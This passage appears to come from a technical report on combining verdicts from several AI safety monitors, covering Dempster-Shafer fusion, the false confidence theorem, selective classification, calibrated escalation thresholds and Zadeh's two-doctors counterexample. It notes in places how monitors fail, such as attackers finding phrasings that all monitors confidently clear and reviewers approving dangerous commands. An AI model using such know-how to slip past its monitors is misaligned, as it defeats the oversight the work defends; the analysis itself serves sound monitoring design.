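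Dempster's rule can easily count the base rate more than once. Black (2013), in *Is Shafer General Bayes?*, considers two experimenters who each put the probability of an event at 25%. The rule combines their figures into 10%, since odds of 1 to 3 multiplied by odds of 1 to 3 are 1 to 9. Black accepts this result if their evidence is independent, but not in the more common situation where they rely on similar evidence. The result is also wrong if neither experimenter has found anything and 25% is just the base rate, because the answer should then still be 25%. Combining calibrated probabilities from monitors carries this risk, because each probability already includes the base rate.

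Shafer expects Bayesian methods to predominate in systems that people use repeatedly under constant conditions, and belief functions to do better when each use combines unusual circumstances. By that standard, Bayesian methods suit monitors on routine traffic with plenty of labelled cases. The case for Dempster-Shafer combination is stronger for a newly deployed model or a new kind of attack, where nobody has measured the verdict rates.

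### Discounting and decisions

Operators can weaken a source they don't fully trust by discounting it. They choose a share d, multiply all the source's masses by 1 − d, and add d to the mass on the whole frame. A discount of 100% turns any verdict into an abstention. If an operator discounts A by 25%, its mass on "harmful" falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and its ignorance mass rises from 0.2 to 0.4. Combining it with B now gives 0.375 for harmful, 0.375 for safe and 0.25 for ignorance. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the probability of harm returns to the base rate.

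Choosing d is difficult. He and colleagues object that discounting often depends on expert judgment, which is subjective and impractical for ordinary users. Labelled cases can help, but d should not simply equal the monitor's error rate. Discounting assumes that an unreliable verdict carries no information, but if a monitor is systematically wrong, its verdicts are considerable evidence for the opposite conclusion.

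To make a decision, the operator usually has to turn the masses into a probability. The most common method, the pignistic transformation, divides the ignorance mass equally among the possibilities. In the example, that gives 0.615 + 0.154/2 = 69%. If all three monitors time out, it gives 50%, the same default that caused trouble when software stored a timeout as a probability, and our operator would stop every such case. Combining the masses with the base rate gives 1% when all three time out.

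Splitting the ignorance mass in proportion to the base rate doesn't solve the problem, because it applies the base rate only to the small mass that A and B left undecided. The result is 0.615 + 0.01 × 0.154, or about 62%. The base rate has to be combined with the monitors' masses using Dempster's rule, so that it also counts against A's flag.

### Turning a model's output into masses

Most monitors return a score or a probability rather than a mass function, so someone has to choose how much weight to assign to ignorance. Two systems from 2026 make that choice in nearly opposite ways.

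Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Audit Risk Assessment*, predict whether a company will have to restate its accounts within two years. One model reads the management's discussion of the business, another uses 28 financial indicators, and a third reads the issues that the auditors singled out. Each returns a calibrated probability p. The system sets the ignorance mass equal to the entropy of that probability:

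ignorance = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

It then divides the rest between high and low risk in the proportion p to 1 − p. Entropy is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 0.5.

This formula treats an uncertain outcome as a lack of evidence. Suppose a company closely resembles 1,000 others, and 500 of them restated their accounts. The evidence for a probability of 50% is excellent, but the system puts the whole mass on the frame and ignores the model. Only 8.2% of the company records in the study had a restatement, so a well-founded 50% is a serious warning, with a likelihood ratio of about 11.

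The formula also makes the opposite error of treating ignorance as evidence. If a model has learned nothing about a company and outputs the base rate of 8.2%, the formula assigns a mass of only 0.41 to ignorance and 0.54 to low risk. With the running example's base rate of 1%, it would assign 0.91 to "safe" for a monitor that hadn't examined the case.

Wang and colleagues also send a company to a human reviewer if the conflict K between any two models exceeds 0.3. The entropy formula makes this threshold hard to reach. If one model puts the risk at 90% and another at 10%, K is only 0.23, too low to trigger a review. The models would have to put the risk at about 92% and 8% to reach the threshold.

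The system nevertheless did well in its test on 640 company records from 2023. Its AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks risky companies above safe ones (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.782. Replacing Dempster's rule with a plain average lowered that to 0.758 and raised the calibration error from 0.052 to 0.081. The test set probably held only about 50 restatements, so the difference in AUROC is small, and the paper doesn't compare the rule with a product of likelihood ratios. A more robust finding, which any fusion rule can use, is that the restatement rate varied with which models indicated high risk. Across all 3,200 records, the rate was 5% when all three models indicated low risk, 25% when only the model reading the auditors' issues indicated high risk, and 52% when all three did.

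In *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) measure ignorance by how poorly a case matches what the system has learned. Their system, FERL, learns if-then rules from labelled data. Each rule applies to a new case with a strength between 0 and 1, depending on how well the case meets the rule's conditions. The rule divides that strength among the classes in the proportions found in training and assigns the remainder to the whole frame.

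| Situation | Entropy method of Wang and colleagues | Rule strength in Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez |
|---|---|---|
| Close match to many past cases, half of them harmful | harmful 0, safe 0, ignorance 1 | harmful 0.5, safe 0.5, ignorance 0 |
| No match to any past case; the probability defaults to a 1% base rate | harmful 0.01, safe 0.91, ignorance 0.08 | harmful 0, safe 0, ignorance 1 |

FERL combines the rules' masses with Dempster's rule, then keeps every class whose mass is below the leading class's by no more than the ignorance mass. If it keeps all the classes, it abstains. For A and B, the cutoff is the 0.615 on "harmful" minus the ignorance mass of 0.154, which is 0.461. "Safe" has only 0.231, so the system would answer "harmful". With A discounted by 25%, the two classes tie and it would abstain. The test ignores the base rate and how bad each kind of mistake is, so a safety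 monitor would need to add them.

On 30 standard datasets, the largest version of FERL returned a single class in 74% of cases, and the set of classes it returned included the right one 92% of the time. An older method that also returns sets of classes returned a single class in 91% of cases, but its sets included the right class only 81% of the time.

When Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez removed a class from training and then tested on it, the ignorance mass gave no useful warning because the rules still applied to many of the unfamiliar cases. They had to add a separate measure of how unusual a case's other features were, and even then the system rejected only 36.5% of the unfamiliar cases at a setting that accepted 95% of familiar ones. A monitor could likewise miss an attack that looks like ordinary traffic.

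They also prove that adding another source can never increase the ignorance mass. In a large tree of overlapping rules, combining the rules repeatedly drives this mass to zero, even though the rules largely repeat the same evidence. FERL avoids this by combining only the rules at the ends of the branches. An operator who keeps adding similar monitors would see the same false gain in certainty.

### The false confidence theorem

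The best argument for giving ignorance its own weight comes from spaceflight. Satellite operators estimate how far apart two objects will pass and compute a probability of collision from the uncertainty in the tracking data. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) examines a well-known oddity of this method, which is that poor data can make the satellites appear safer. As the data get worse, the computed probability first rises and then falls, because the possible positions spread over a larger area and the objects would miss each other in most of it.

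The effect can hide a real collision. If the best estimate is a direct hit, the computed probability of collision is

1 − exp(−R² / 2S²)

where R is the combined radius of the two objects and S is the uncertainty in their relative position. This is also the highest value that any estimate can produce. When S is ten times R, it is 0.5%, so the operator will always be at least 99.5% confident that the satellites are safe, even if they are about to collide. Balch and colleagues report that uncertainties larger than this are normal.

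A low alarm threshold helps, but it catches fewer head-on collisions as S grows relative to R. A NASA group treated any probability above 0.044% as high risk. That threshold catches 91% of head-on collisions when S is ten times R and 65% when S is twenty times R. It catches none when S is more than about 34 times R, because the computed probability can't reach 0.044%.

Balch and colleagues blame additivity, the requirement that the probabilities of collision and no collision sum to 1. When data are poor, little belief in a collision is reasonable, but additivity then forces a strong belief in safety. A mass function can instead leave the remaining weight on the whole frame, the set containing both outcomes.

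Their false confidence theorem generalises the point to any continuous quantity that an analyst estimates from noisy data and describes with an ordinary probability density. For any level of confidence and any frequency short of 100%, there is some false statement to which the method will give at least that much confidence at least that often. The proof uses an interval around the true value so narrow that the analysis almost always puts nearly all the probability outside it. The statement "the value lies outside this interval" is false, but it nearly always receives high confidence.

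The theorem doesn't by itself justify Dempster's rule. Balch and colleagues point out that a slightly non-additive method can be almost as misleading as an additive one. They propose a stricter test, the Martin-Liu validity criterion, which allows a false statement to receive a belief of 1 − α or more at most a share α of the time. Monitor A passes, because the criterion allows a belief of 0.8 in harm on up to 20% of safe cases and A flags only 5% of them. But if an operator adds an exact copy of A and combines the two as if they were independent, the belief rises to 0.96. The criterion allows a belief that high on at most 4% of safe cases, and the two monitors still flag 5%, so the combination fails.

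A confidence distribution is another remedy, and it has no ignorance mass. It looks like a Bayesian result but has guaranteed error rates over repeated use. Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, compared it with the standard Bayesian method by simulating two satellites that were barely on a collision course, with 100,000 noisy measurements at each noise level. The Bayesian method grew more confident of a miss as the noise increased, while the confidence distribution put the chance of a miss above 95% in only 5% of the simulations. Balch and colleagues maintain that such distributions still produce false confidence in some statements. Cunen and colleagues claim only that statements about intervals, such as "the distance is less than R", are free of it.

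### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians answer that collisions are rare, so someone who knows almost nothing about two satellites should think a collision unlikely. Commenters on the forum post *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* compare this to a lottery, where a player has no idea which numbers will come up but can still safely predict a loss. They also find the proof unremarkable, and compare it to drawing a tiny circle around a bullet hole after the shot. Anyone would have been nearly certain beforehand that the bullet would miss that circle, and drawing it afterwards doesn't show that the earlier judgment was foolish.

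*Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) concedes that some examples are trivial in this way but argues that the problem also affects many harmless-looking hypotheses. *An exposition of the false confidence theorem* (Carmichael and Williams, 2018) finds that the extreme cases tend to arise when an analyst computes a nonlinear function of several uncertain quantities. The distance between two satellites, which depends on the squares of their coordinates, is one such function.

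Much then depends on where the prior probabilities come from. According to *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian--frequentist via media* (2023), there is no false confidence if they are real and belong in the model. The standard collision formula has a prior that few users notice. *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (Carpenter, Davison and colleagues, 2025) shows that this prior amounts to assuming that every relative position in infinite space is equally likely. Restricting the positions to the region that operators screen changes the result little and implies a prior chance of collision of about one in a million. Although "99.5% safe" may sound reassuring, a computed collision probability of 0.5% is 5,000 times that prior and a reason for alarm.

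However, this prior may not match how often satellites really collide. Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, warn that the computed probabilities may not add up to the expected long-term number of collisions, because the formula relies on a questionable hidden assumption. Practitioners still use the formula. Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, acknowledge that it can give a false sense of safety but conclude that operators deciding whether to move a satellite should treat these low probabilities like any others.

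The two sides are partly concerned with different error rates. If the prior is right, one in 10,000 of the encounters with a computed probability of 0.01% will end in a collision. But a threshold of 0.01% can miss more than one collision in 10,000. Carpenter and colleagues simulated 10,000 predictions for satellites heading for a direct hit, with an uncertainty ten times the combined radius, and 2% of the predictions fell below that threshold, which is 200 times the miss rate an operator might have assumed from it.

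The same issue arises with monitors, although the theorem doesn't cover them because "harmful or safe" is not a continuous quantity. After three random timeouts, Bayesian fusion still puts the probability of safety at 99%. That figure is well calibrated and adequate for an operator who weighs the expected loss of each decision. But an operator who has promised to catch 95% of harmful cases could break that promise if timeouts were common, so they would need to know how often the monitors produced no evidence.

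## The theory of selective classification: answer only where errors can be bounded

An operator can stay within a promised maximum error rate by answering fewer cases. Selective classification does this by escalating every case whose confidence score falls below a threshold.

### Selective risk and coverage

A selective classifier consists of a classifier, which picks a verdict for every case, and a selection function, which decides whether to return that verdict. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, describe its performance by its coverage and its selective risk, which is the average cost of its errors on the cases it answers. If all errors cost the same, the selective risk is an error rate:

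selective risk = wrong answers / answered cases

In the running example, monitor A answers 8,990 of 10,000 cases, so its coverage is 89.9%. It clears 10 harmful cases and flags 495 safe ones, so its selective risk is 5.6%.

Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers selective risk. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold. If the confidence score is unrelated to correctness, the curve is flat, because escalating cases at random doesn't change the error rate among the rest.

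When harm is rare, a monitor can have a low selective risk and still be useless. A monitor that clears everything has 100% coverage and a 1% selective risk, so it beats A on both measures while missing every harmful case. The operator therefore has to weight misses more heavily or set a separate limit for errors on harmful cases.

### Chow's rule

Chow's rule gives the best policy when the operator can put a price on a review. Suppose that a false alarm costs 1, a miss costs 10 and a review costs 0.3, and that reviewers always get the case right. If the probability of harm is p, the expected costs are:

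- 10p for clearing the case
- 1 − p for flagging it
- 0.3 for sending it to a reviewer

The operator should choose the option with the lowest expected cost, which means clearing the case if p is below 3%, flagging it if p is above 70%, and sending it to a reviewer otherwise. If both kinds of error cost 1, this becomes the textbook rule of answering only when the probability of being wrong is lower than the cost of a review.

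The product rule put the running example at 13.9%. The expected cost is 1.39 for clearing the case and 0.86 for flagging it, so the operator should send it for review, which costs only 0.3. A review that cost more than 0.91 would never be worthwhile, because either flagging or clearing would be cheaper at any probability.

Real reviewers make mistakes. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. With a reviewer who refuses at that rate, the expected loss from escalating the running example rises from 0.3 to about 1.5, and flagging it becomes the better choice.

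Many operators can't measure a review and a missed attack on the same scale. They can instead set a maximum selective risk and answer as many cases as possible, or set a minimum coverage and minimize the selective risk. Franc and colleagues prove that these two problems and Chow's have the same kind of solution, in which the system answers every case whose expected loss is below a cutoff and rejects every case above it. The system may need to choose randomly for cases exactly at the cutoff.

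The confidence score therefore only has to rank the cases correctly. If a judge reports 90% confidence but is right 75% of the time, the operator can move the threshold. But no threshold helps if its confidence is just as high when it is wrong as when it is right, and AI judges are often confident even when the evidence conflicts. Rabanser (2025) proves in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that recalibrating scores without changing their order can't repair a bad ranking.

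### A guarantee from labelled cases

A threshold may look safe on a calibration set only because of luck. To allow for this, the Clopper-Pearson bound gives the highest true error rate at which the chance of seeing so few errors is still at least a chosen level, usually 5%.

The calculation is short when there are no errors. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of answering n independent cases without an error would be 0.95ⁿ. This is 5.1% for 58 cases and 4.8% for 59. An operator therefore needs 59 answered cases without an error to certify an error rate under 5% with 95% confidence. A single error raises the requirement to 93 cases, and certifying a rate under 1% takes 299 cases without an error. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, give the general formula for w errors among m answered cases:

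upper bound = the (1 − δ) quantile of a Beta(w + 1, m − w) distribution

Here δ is the accepted chance that an unlucky calibration set produces a bound that is too low.

The requirement is much harder to meet for misses, because the 59 cases must all be harmful. Monitor C answers 60% of harmful cases, so at a base rate of 1% an operator would have to label nearly 10,000 random cases to find 59 harmful ones that C answers, and C would have to get all 59 right. Even a perfect score on the 52 harmful actions that Anthropic used to test its judge would have given a bound of 5.6%. Operators can write harmful examples themselves, but then the guarantee covers only harm like those examples.

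An operator who tries hundreds of thresholds on the same calibration set and keeps the best may choose one that passed by luck. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) avoids this with fixed-sequence testing, which starts with a strict threshold, loosens it step by step, and stops when the upper bound exceeds the limit. The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one it reaches passes, and the chance of that is at most δ. For a 5% limit at 95% confidence, the starting threshold must accept at least 59 cases to make a pass possible.

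### Conformal prediction sets

A conformal prediction set is a list of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, say 95%. The method assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. It works as follows:

1. For each of n calibration cases, calculate how badly the true label fits. A simple score is 1 minus the probability that the monitor gave to that label.
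2. Sort the scores in increasing order. The cutoff is the score at position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up.
3. For a new case, list every label whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

With 19 calibration cases, the cutoff is the highest of their scores. The new case is equally likely to rank anywhere among all 20, so the score of its true label exceeds the cutoff at most one time in 20.

With a cutoff of 0.9, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 10%. The running example has a 13.9% probability of harm, so its set is {harmful, safe}. This set rules out neither label, so it acts as an abstention. A set with one label acts as a flag or a clear. A low cutoff can also produce an empty set, which is another reason to escalate.

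The 95% applies to all the sets together, including those with two labels, which can't be wrong. If 80% of cases get both labels, errors on 5% of all cases would fall entirely within the other 20%, so a quarter of the system's actual answers could be wrong. A conformal layer, such as the one in a comparison of fusion schemes on 1,000 court cases, therefore needs a separate check on its single-label sets.

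The guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, so 19 cases can be enough. The Clopper-Pearson bound needs 59 because it protects against an unlucky draw.

### Combining several monitors

An operator can combine monitors by turning each verdict into a prediction set. A flag becomes {harmful}, a clear becomes {safe} and an abstention becomes {harmful, safe}. The operator can then keep the labels that appear in all the sets, in more than half of them, or in at least one.

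The choice greatly affects coverage. If three monitors each answer 80% of cases and abstain independently, all three answer in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases, and at least one answers in 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%. The last column of the table assumes that each monitor's set omits the true label in at most 5% of all cases.

| Labels kept | When the system answers | Highest possible coverage | Guaranteed limit on errors |
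|---|---|---|---|
| Those in any set | All three monitors answer and agree | 51.2% | 5% |
| Those in more than half of the sets | At least two return the same answer | 89.6% | 7.5% |
| Those in every set | At least one answers and none disagrees | 99.2% | 15% |

Gasparin and Ramdas (2024) study the majority rule in *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote*. With three sets, the vote excludes the true label only if at least two sets omit it. If each set omits it on at most 5% of cases, the average number of omissions per case is at most 3 × 5% = 0.15, so two or more can occur on at most 0.15 / 2 = 7.5% of cases. As the number of monitors grows, this bound approaches twice the error rate of a single monitor.

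The actual error rate depends on how the monitors' mistakes overlap. It is 0.7% if they err independently and 5% if they always err together. It is highest, at 7.5%, when mistakes always come in pairs and each of the three pairs is wrong on 2.5% of cases. Each monitor's own error rate is 5% in all three situations, so the operator can't tell from those rates which one applies.

In the running example, A's {harmful} and B's {safe} have no label in common, so the rule that requires unanimity among the monitors that answer escalates the case whatever C returns. The majority vote also escalates it, because each label appears in two of the three sets. Under this rule C's abstention matters, because if C had flagged the case, A and C would have outvoted B.

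The next table compares three policies on 10,000 cases from the running example, using the costs from the section on Chow's rule. It assumes that the monitors err independently and that reviewers are always right.

| Policy | Harmful cases missed | False alarms | Cases reviewed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone, with abstentions reviewed | 10 | 495 | 1,010 | 898 |
| Unanimity among those that answer | 4 | 47 | 1,864 | 650 |
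| Chow's rule with the product rule's probability | 13 | 7 | 279 | 225 |

Unanimity removes most of A's false alarms but sends almost a fifth of all cases to reviewers. Many of these reviews are wasteful. For example, unanimity escalates a case when A flags it and B and C clear it, although the probability of harm is only 0.5%. Yet it clears a case when B clears it and A and C abstain, although the probability of harm is 2.3%. The result of Franc and colleagues implies that a policy can't be optimal if it answers riskier cases while escalating safer ones.

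However, Chow's rule needs accurate verdict rates and a base rate, while unanimity needs neither. An operator who has promised to catch 95% of harmful cases would also prefer unanimity here, since it misses 4% of them and Chow's rule misses 13%. Setting a higher penalty for a miss would reduce the miss rate of Chow's rule but require more reviews.

Disagreement within an ensemble is an established reason to abstain, as Hendrickx and colleagues note in their survey. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, base a statistical test on it. They train several copies of a model from different random starting points, and the ensemble answers only if the leading label's majority is larger than coin tosses would plausibly produce. At a 5% significance level, nine votes out of ten are enough, but three monitors could never pass, because three fair coin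 tosses all land the same way 25% of the time. In most of their tests, ensembles of ten abstained on 1% to 5% of cases.

The test guarantees only that the answer is probably the one that most models trained this way would give. If the training data lead every copy to the same mistake, the ensemble will consistently make that mistake.

### Why the whole policy needs its own calibration

Even if every monitor's error rate is guaranteed to stay below some limit, the combined system's error rate can exceed it. Suppose three monitors all answer the same 95 easy cases correctly. Each also answers five hard cases on which the other two abstain, and gets all five wrong, so its error rate is 5%. If the system answers whenever all the monitors that don't abstain agree, it answers 110 cases and gets 15 wrong, an error rate of 13.6%.

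A cascade, in which each judge passes its uncertain cases to a stronger one, has a similar problem. Suppose a strong judge errs on 2% of 800 easy cases and 17% of 200 hard ones, for an overall error rate of 5%. If a weaker judge handles all the easy cases, the strong judge receives only the hard ones and errs on 17% of them.

Jung and colleagues solve this by calibrating each judge on the cases that earlier judges left unanswered. They divide δ equally among the judges to keep the chance of any faulty certificate in the cascade below δ. The cascade's error rate is a weighted average of the judges' error rates on the cases they answer, so it can't exceed the highest of them.

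An operator can also treat the whole system as a single monitor. If every threshold is fixed in advance, each calibration case ends in a right answer, a wrong answer or an escalation. The operator counts the wrong answers among the answered cases and applies the Clopper-Pearson bound to that count. Badshah and colleagues prove that this works for a policy with two thresholds. The argument requires only that the calibration cases are independent draws from the same source as future cases, so the monitors don't have to be independent of each other.

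### Experiments with AI judges

Jung and colleagues tested their cascade on pairs of AI-written texts, where the judge predicted which one people preferred. Mistral-7B judged first, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4. To measure a judge's confidence, they prompted it up to five times with different examples of human judgments and averaged the results. On one set of chat responses, this cut GPT-4's calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095. They calibrated the thresholds on 500 labelled pairs, accepted a 10% chance of failure, and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data.

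For summaries of online posts, the target was 90% agreement with people. The cascade answered 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of the splits, about as often as guaranteed. Taking GPT-4's confidence scores at face value met the target in only 42% of the splits. Choosing GPT-4's threshold from its measured error rate, with no allowance for chance, met it in 47.5% and answered 57.7% of cases. The allowance therefore made the guarantee reliable with little loss of coverage.

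On real chatbot conversations with a target of 85%, the cascade answered 63.2% of cases and met the target in 91% of the splits. GPT-4 gave only 17.5% of those answers. The cascade tended to abstain on disputed cases. On average, 82% of people chose the more popular response where it abstained, compared with 90% where it answered.

Badshah and colleagues studied judges that check factual answers. An uncertain judge got a second attempt with three web search results, and abstained if it was still uncertain. They used 2,000 questions from each of four datasets and averaged the results over 100 splits, each with half of the questions used for calibration. The average error rate stayed at or below the target in every configuration. With a target of 20%, the second attempt raised the coverage of the judge Qwen3-8B from 7% to 82% on one dataset and from 5% to 74% on HotpotQA.

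The search results may have raised coverage less than these figures suggest. When Badshah and colleagues ran the second prompt without search results, coverage on HotpotQA was still 57%, so much of the gain there seems to come from the new prompt. Their labels came from a language model that compared each answer with a reference, so the certified error rate measures disagreement with that model.

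The headline thresholds also have no strict guarantee, because Badshah and colleagues searched up to a million pairs and kept the one with the highest coverage. Correcting for a million attempts raises the number of error-free cases needed to certify a 5% error limit from 59 to 328, and reduces coverage from 82% to 5%. This correction is too severe because neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same cases, and Badshah and colleagues expect the attainable coverage to be much closer to 82%. Operators can avoid the problem by choosing thresholds on one set of labelled cases and certifying them on another.

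*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* ranks the decisions of judge panels by risk without labels. Its risk score rises when the panel as a whole favours neither option, or when a judge's confidence doesn't match what the other judges' answers would predict. Where the data allow, it also rises when swapping the order of the options or rewording the instructions changes the verdicts.

Across five benchmarks and five voting rules, keeping the 80% of decisions with the lowest estimated risk raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 percentage points over accepting all of them. Keeping the safest 50% raised it by 12.2 points. A simpler score, the uncertainty of the panel's average probability, gives most of this benefit. With majority voting, the error rate was about 27% across all decisions, 14.7% in the half that the new method rated safest, and 17.4% in the half that the simpler score rated safest.

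The new score is more useful when the judges agree. In one chatbot comparison, the whole panel chose the wrong response, but the score was very high because the verdicts depended heavily on how the question was presented. A unanimity rule would have accepted that decision. The ranking comes with no guarantee, but an operator could use it as the confidence score in a calibrated policy, since the Clopper-Pearson bound works with any score.

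### When new cases differ from the calibration set

All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the calibration set, and attackers have a strong incentive to break that assumption. If they find a phrasing that all three monitors confidently clear, the system will keep clearing it, and the old certificate will still show an error rate under 5%.

Milder changes have caused little trouble so far. Jung and colleagues calibrated their cascade on responses from some chatbots and tested it on responses from others, and it still met its targets in more than 90% of the splits. When Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches three months later, more than half of the top results had changed, but the error rates stayed below their limits. Neither experiment included anyone trying to fool the judges.

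A confidence threshold may miss unfamiliar cases. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that most standard classifiers learn only what separates the classes, so their confidence doesn't indicate whether a case resembles the training data. A separate filter can check the resemblance and escalate unusual cases before they reach the classifier.

Escalation can also hide a rising error rate, because people label only the escalated cases and never see the system's wrong answers. Operators can correct for this by regularly labelling a random sample of answered cases. Each new sample of 59 with no errors renews a 5% limit on the overall error rate. But at a base rate of 1%, more than half of such samples would contain no harmful cases, so tracking misses takes far more labels.

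## Constructed counterexamples: Zadeh's two doctors and the source that is ignored

Dempster's rule discards the mass that lies on contradictions and scales up the rest. When the sources contradict each other almost completely, the scaling can turn a very small mass into certainty. Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy set theory, made this objection in 1979 with an example about two doctors, and researchers were still publishing answers to it in 2025.

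### Two doctors

A patient has meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour, and only one of them. Doctor 1 puts 0.99 on meningitis and 0.01 on a tumour. Doctor 2 puts 0.99 on concussion and 0.01 on a tumour. Dempster's rule multiplies their masses:

| | Doctor 2: concussion, 0.99 | Doctor 2: tumour, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1: meningitis, 0.99 | no overlap, 0.9801 | no overlap, 0.0099 |
| Doctor 1: tumour, 0.01 | no overlap, 0.0099 | tumour, 0.0001 |

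Only the last cell is free of contradiction, so K is 0.9999. The rule divides the remaining 0.0001 by 1 − K, which is also 0.0001, so the combined belief in a tumour is 1, or certainty, even though both doctors thought a tumour very unlikely.

Dezert and Smarandache show in *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* that the two small numbers can take any values above zero and the resulting belief is still 1. They add that no rational surgeon would operate based on this result.

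The example is more worrying when the monitors choose among sabotage, honest error and harmless. Suppose one monitor puts 0.99 on sabotage and 0.01 on harmless, while another puts 0.99 on honest error and 0.01 on harmless. Sabotage and honest error both count as harmful here, so each monitor gives a 99% probability that the case is harmful, yet Dempster's rule combines their verdicts into a belief of 1 that it is harmless.

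The conclusion reverses if the operator merges sabotage and honest error into one possibility before combining. Both monitors then put 0.99 on "harmful", K is only 0.02, and the combined belief in harm is 99.99%. Merging discards the monitors' disagreement about the kind of harm, but an operator who only has to decide whether to stop the case doesn't need to know the kind, and the merged calculation is much safer.

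### The effect of the zeros

A Bayesian who takes the doctors' numbers literally gets the same answer. If the three diseases are equally common and the doctors have independent evidence, multiplying the doctors' probabilities gives 0.99 × 0 for meningitis, 0 × 0.99 for concussion and 0.01 × 0.01 for a tumour. Only the tumour has a nonzero product, so its probability after normalising is 1. *Make evidence theory probabilistic again* (Xu, Yang and Wang, 2025) proves that Dempster's rule and Bayes' rule agree whenever all the mass is on single possibilities, if the prior enters once and each further piece of evidence enters as a normalised likelihood.

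The problem therefore comes from the zeros. Doctor 1 gives concussion no chance at all, Doctor 2 gives meningitis no chance at all, and multiplication can never undo a zero. Very small changes to the inputs remove the strange result:

| Change to both doctors' masses | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Move 0.0001 to the excluded disease | 33.2% | 33.2% | 33.6% | 0% |
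| Move 0.01 to the excluded disease | 49.7% | 49.7% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Discount by 1% | 49.0% | 49.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Discount by 10% | 46.9% | 46.9% | 1.0% | 5.3% |
| Discount by 20% | 44.0% | 44.0% | 0.9% | 11.1% |

The tumour comes out as the most probable diagnosis only if each doctor gives the disease they exclude a probability below about 1 in 10,000. Few doctors or monitors could justify that much certainty.

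Discounting works so well here because the contradiction is evidence that at least one doctor is unreliable. Suppose each has a 99% chance of being reliable. Before they report, there is a 98% chance that both are. But two reliable doctors would almost never produce these reports together, so afterwards the chance that both are reliable is only 0.5%. Without discounting, that chance is fixed at 100% from the start, so the contradiction can't lower it.

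Zeros can enter a monitoring system by accident. A model judge that reports whole percentages will round 0.3% down to zero. A table of verdict rates contains a zero wherever the calibration set had no such case. A classifier trained only to tell honest errors from harmless actions has no label for sabotage. Software that copies its output into a frame with three possibilities will therefore record a zero for sabotage in every case, because of how the classifier was built and not because of any evidence about the case.

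### Whether the rule or the model is at fault

Zadeh argued that the doctors' reports should not be combined at all. *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (Zadeh, 1986) presents the theory in terms of databases, where a mass function summarises a table column whose entries may be vague, such as an age range for each employee. *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Yen, 1987) explains that Zadeh considered two mass functions combinable only if the tables behind them could match row by row without contradiction. In terms of probability, at least one distribution must fit both. The doctors' reports fail this test because no distribution can give meningitis a probability of both 99% and zero.

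Zadeh's test is so strict that it would also forbid combining monitors A and B from the earlier calculation. A put 0.8 on "harmful" and B put 0.6 on "safe", but no distribution makes harm at least 80% likely and safety at least 60% likely. Yen replies that each mass function describes what follows from one source's evidence, not frequencies in a shared population. On that reading, Dempster's rule applies unless the contradiction is total. This suits AI monitoring better, since an operator most needs a fusion rule when the monitors disagree.

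Haenni defended the rule in a 2005 conference paper, arguing that Zadeh's model was wrong. Dezert and Smarandache, in *DSmT*, describe two alternative models that Haenni proposed. One allows the patient to have several of the diseases at once. The other treats the doctors as less than fully reliable and discounts each by 20%.

Documentation for a belief-function package distributed by the R Project, which maintains statistical software, describes another model. Doctor 1 never mentions concussion and Doctor 2 never mentions meningitis, so perhaps each considered only two diseases. The model assumes only that at least one doctor is right. It puts 0.98 on "meningitis or concussion" and gives the tumour a plausibility of about 2%. But under this assumption, agreement no longer strengthens a conclusion. If two monitors each put 0.8 on "harmful" and 0.2 on the whole frame, the combined belief in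 harm is 0.64, less than either monitor gave alone.

Dezert and Smarandache reject both of Haenni's alternatives. To rule out overlap, they replace the diseases with three classes of whole numbers, those that leave a remainder of 0, 1 or 2 when divided by 3. They also ask why the discount should be 20% and not 15% or 22%. Finally, they deny that conflict shows a source is unreliable, since one professor can call a student very good and another call the same student very bad, and both can be right if one means mathematics and the other English.

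The professors support Haenni's side of the argument. They are answering different questions, so it would be a mistake to put their answers into the same frame. The complaint about the 20% discount also matters little in this example, because every discount between 1% and 20% leaves the tumour at around 1%. The choice of discount matters more for the ignorance mass, which varies from 0.5% to 11% over that range.

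The remainders rule out the first alternative, but they also make Dempster's answer look more reasonable. If one perfectly reliable source rules out a remainder of 1 and another rules out 0, the remainder must be 2, however low a probability each gave it. Haenni made much the same argument when Dezert and Smarandache presented a similar example at a conference, and they replied that his argument confuses objective probability with the subjective opinions of experts.

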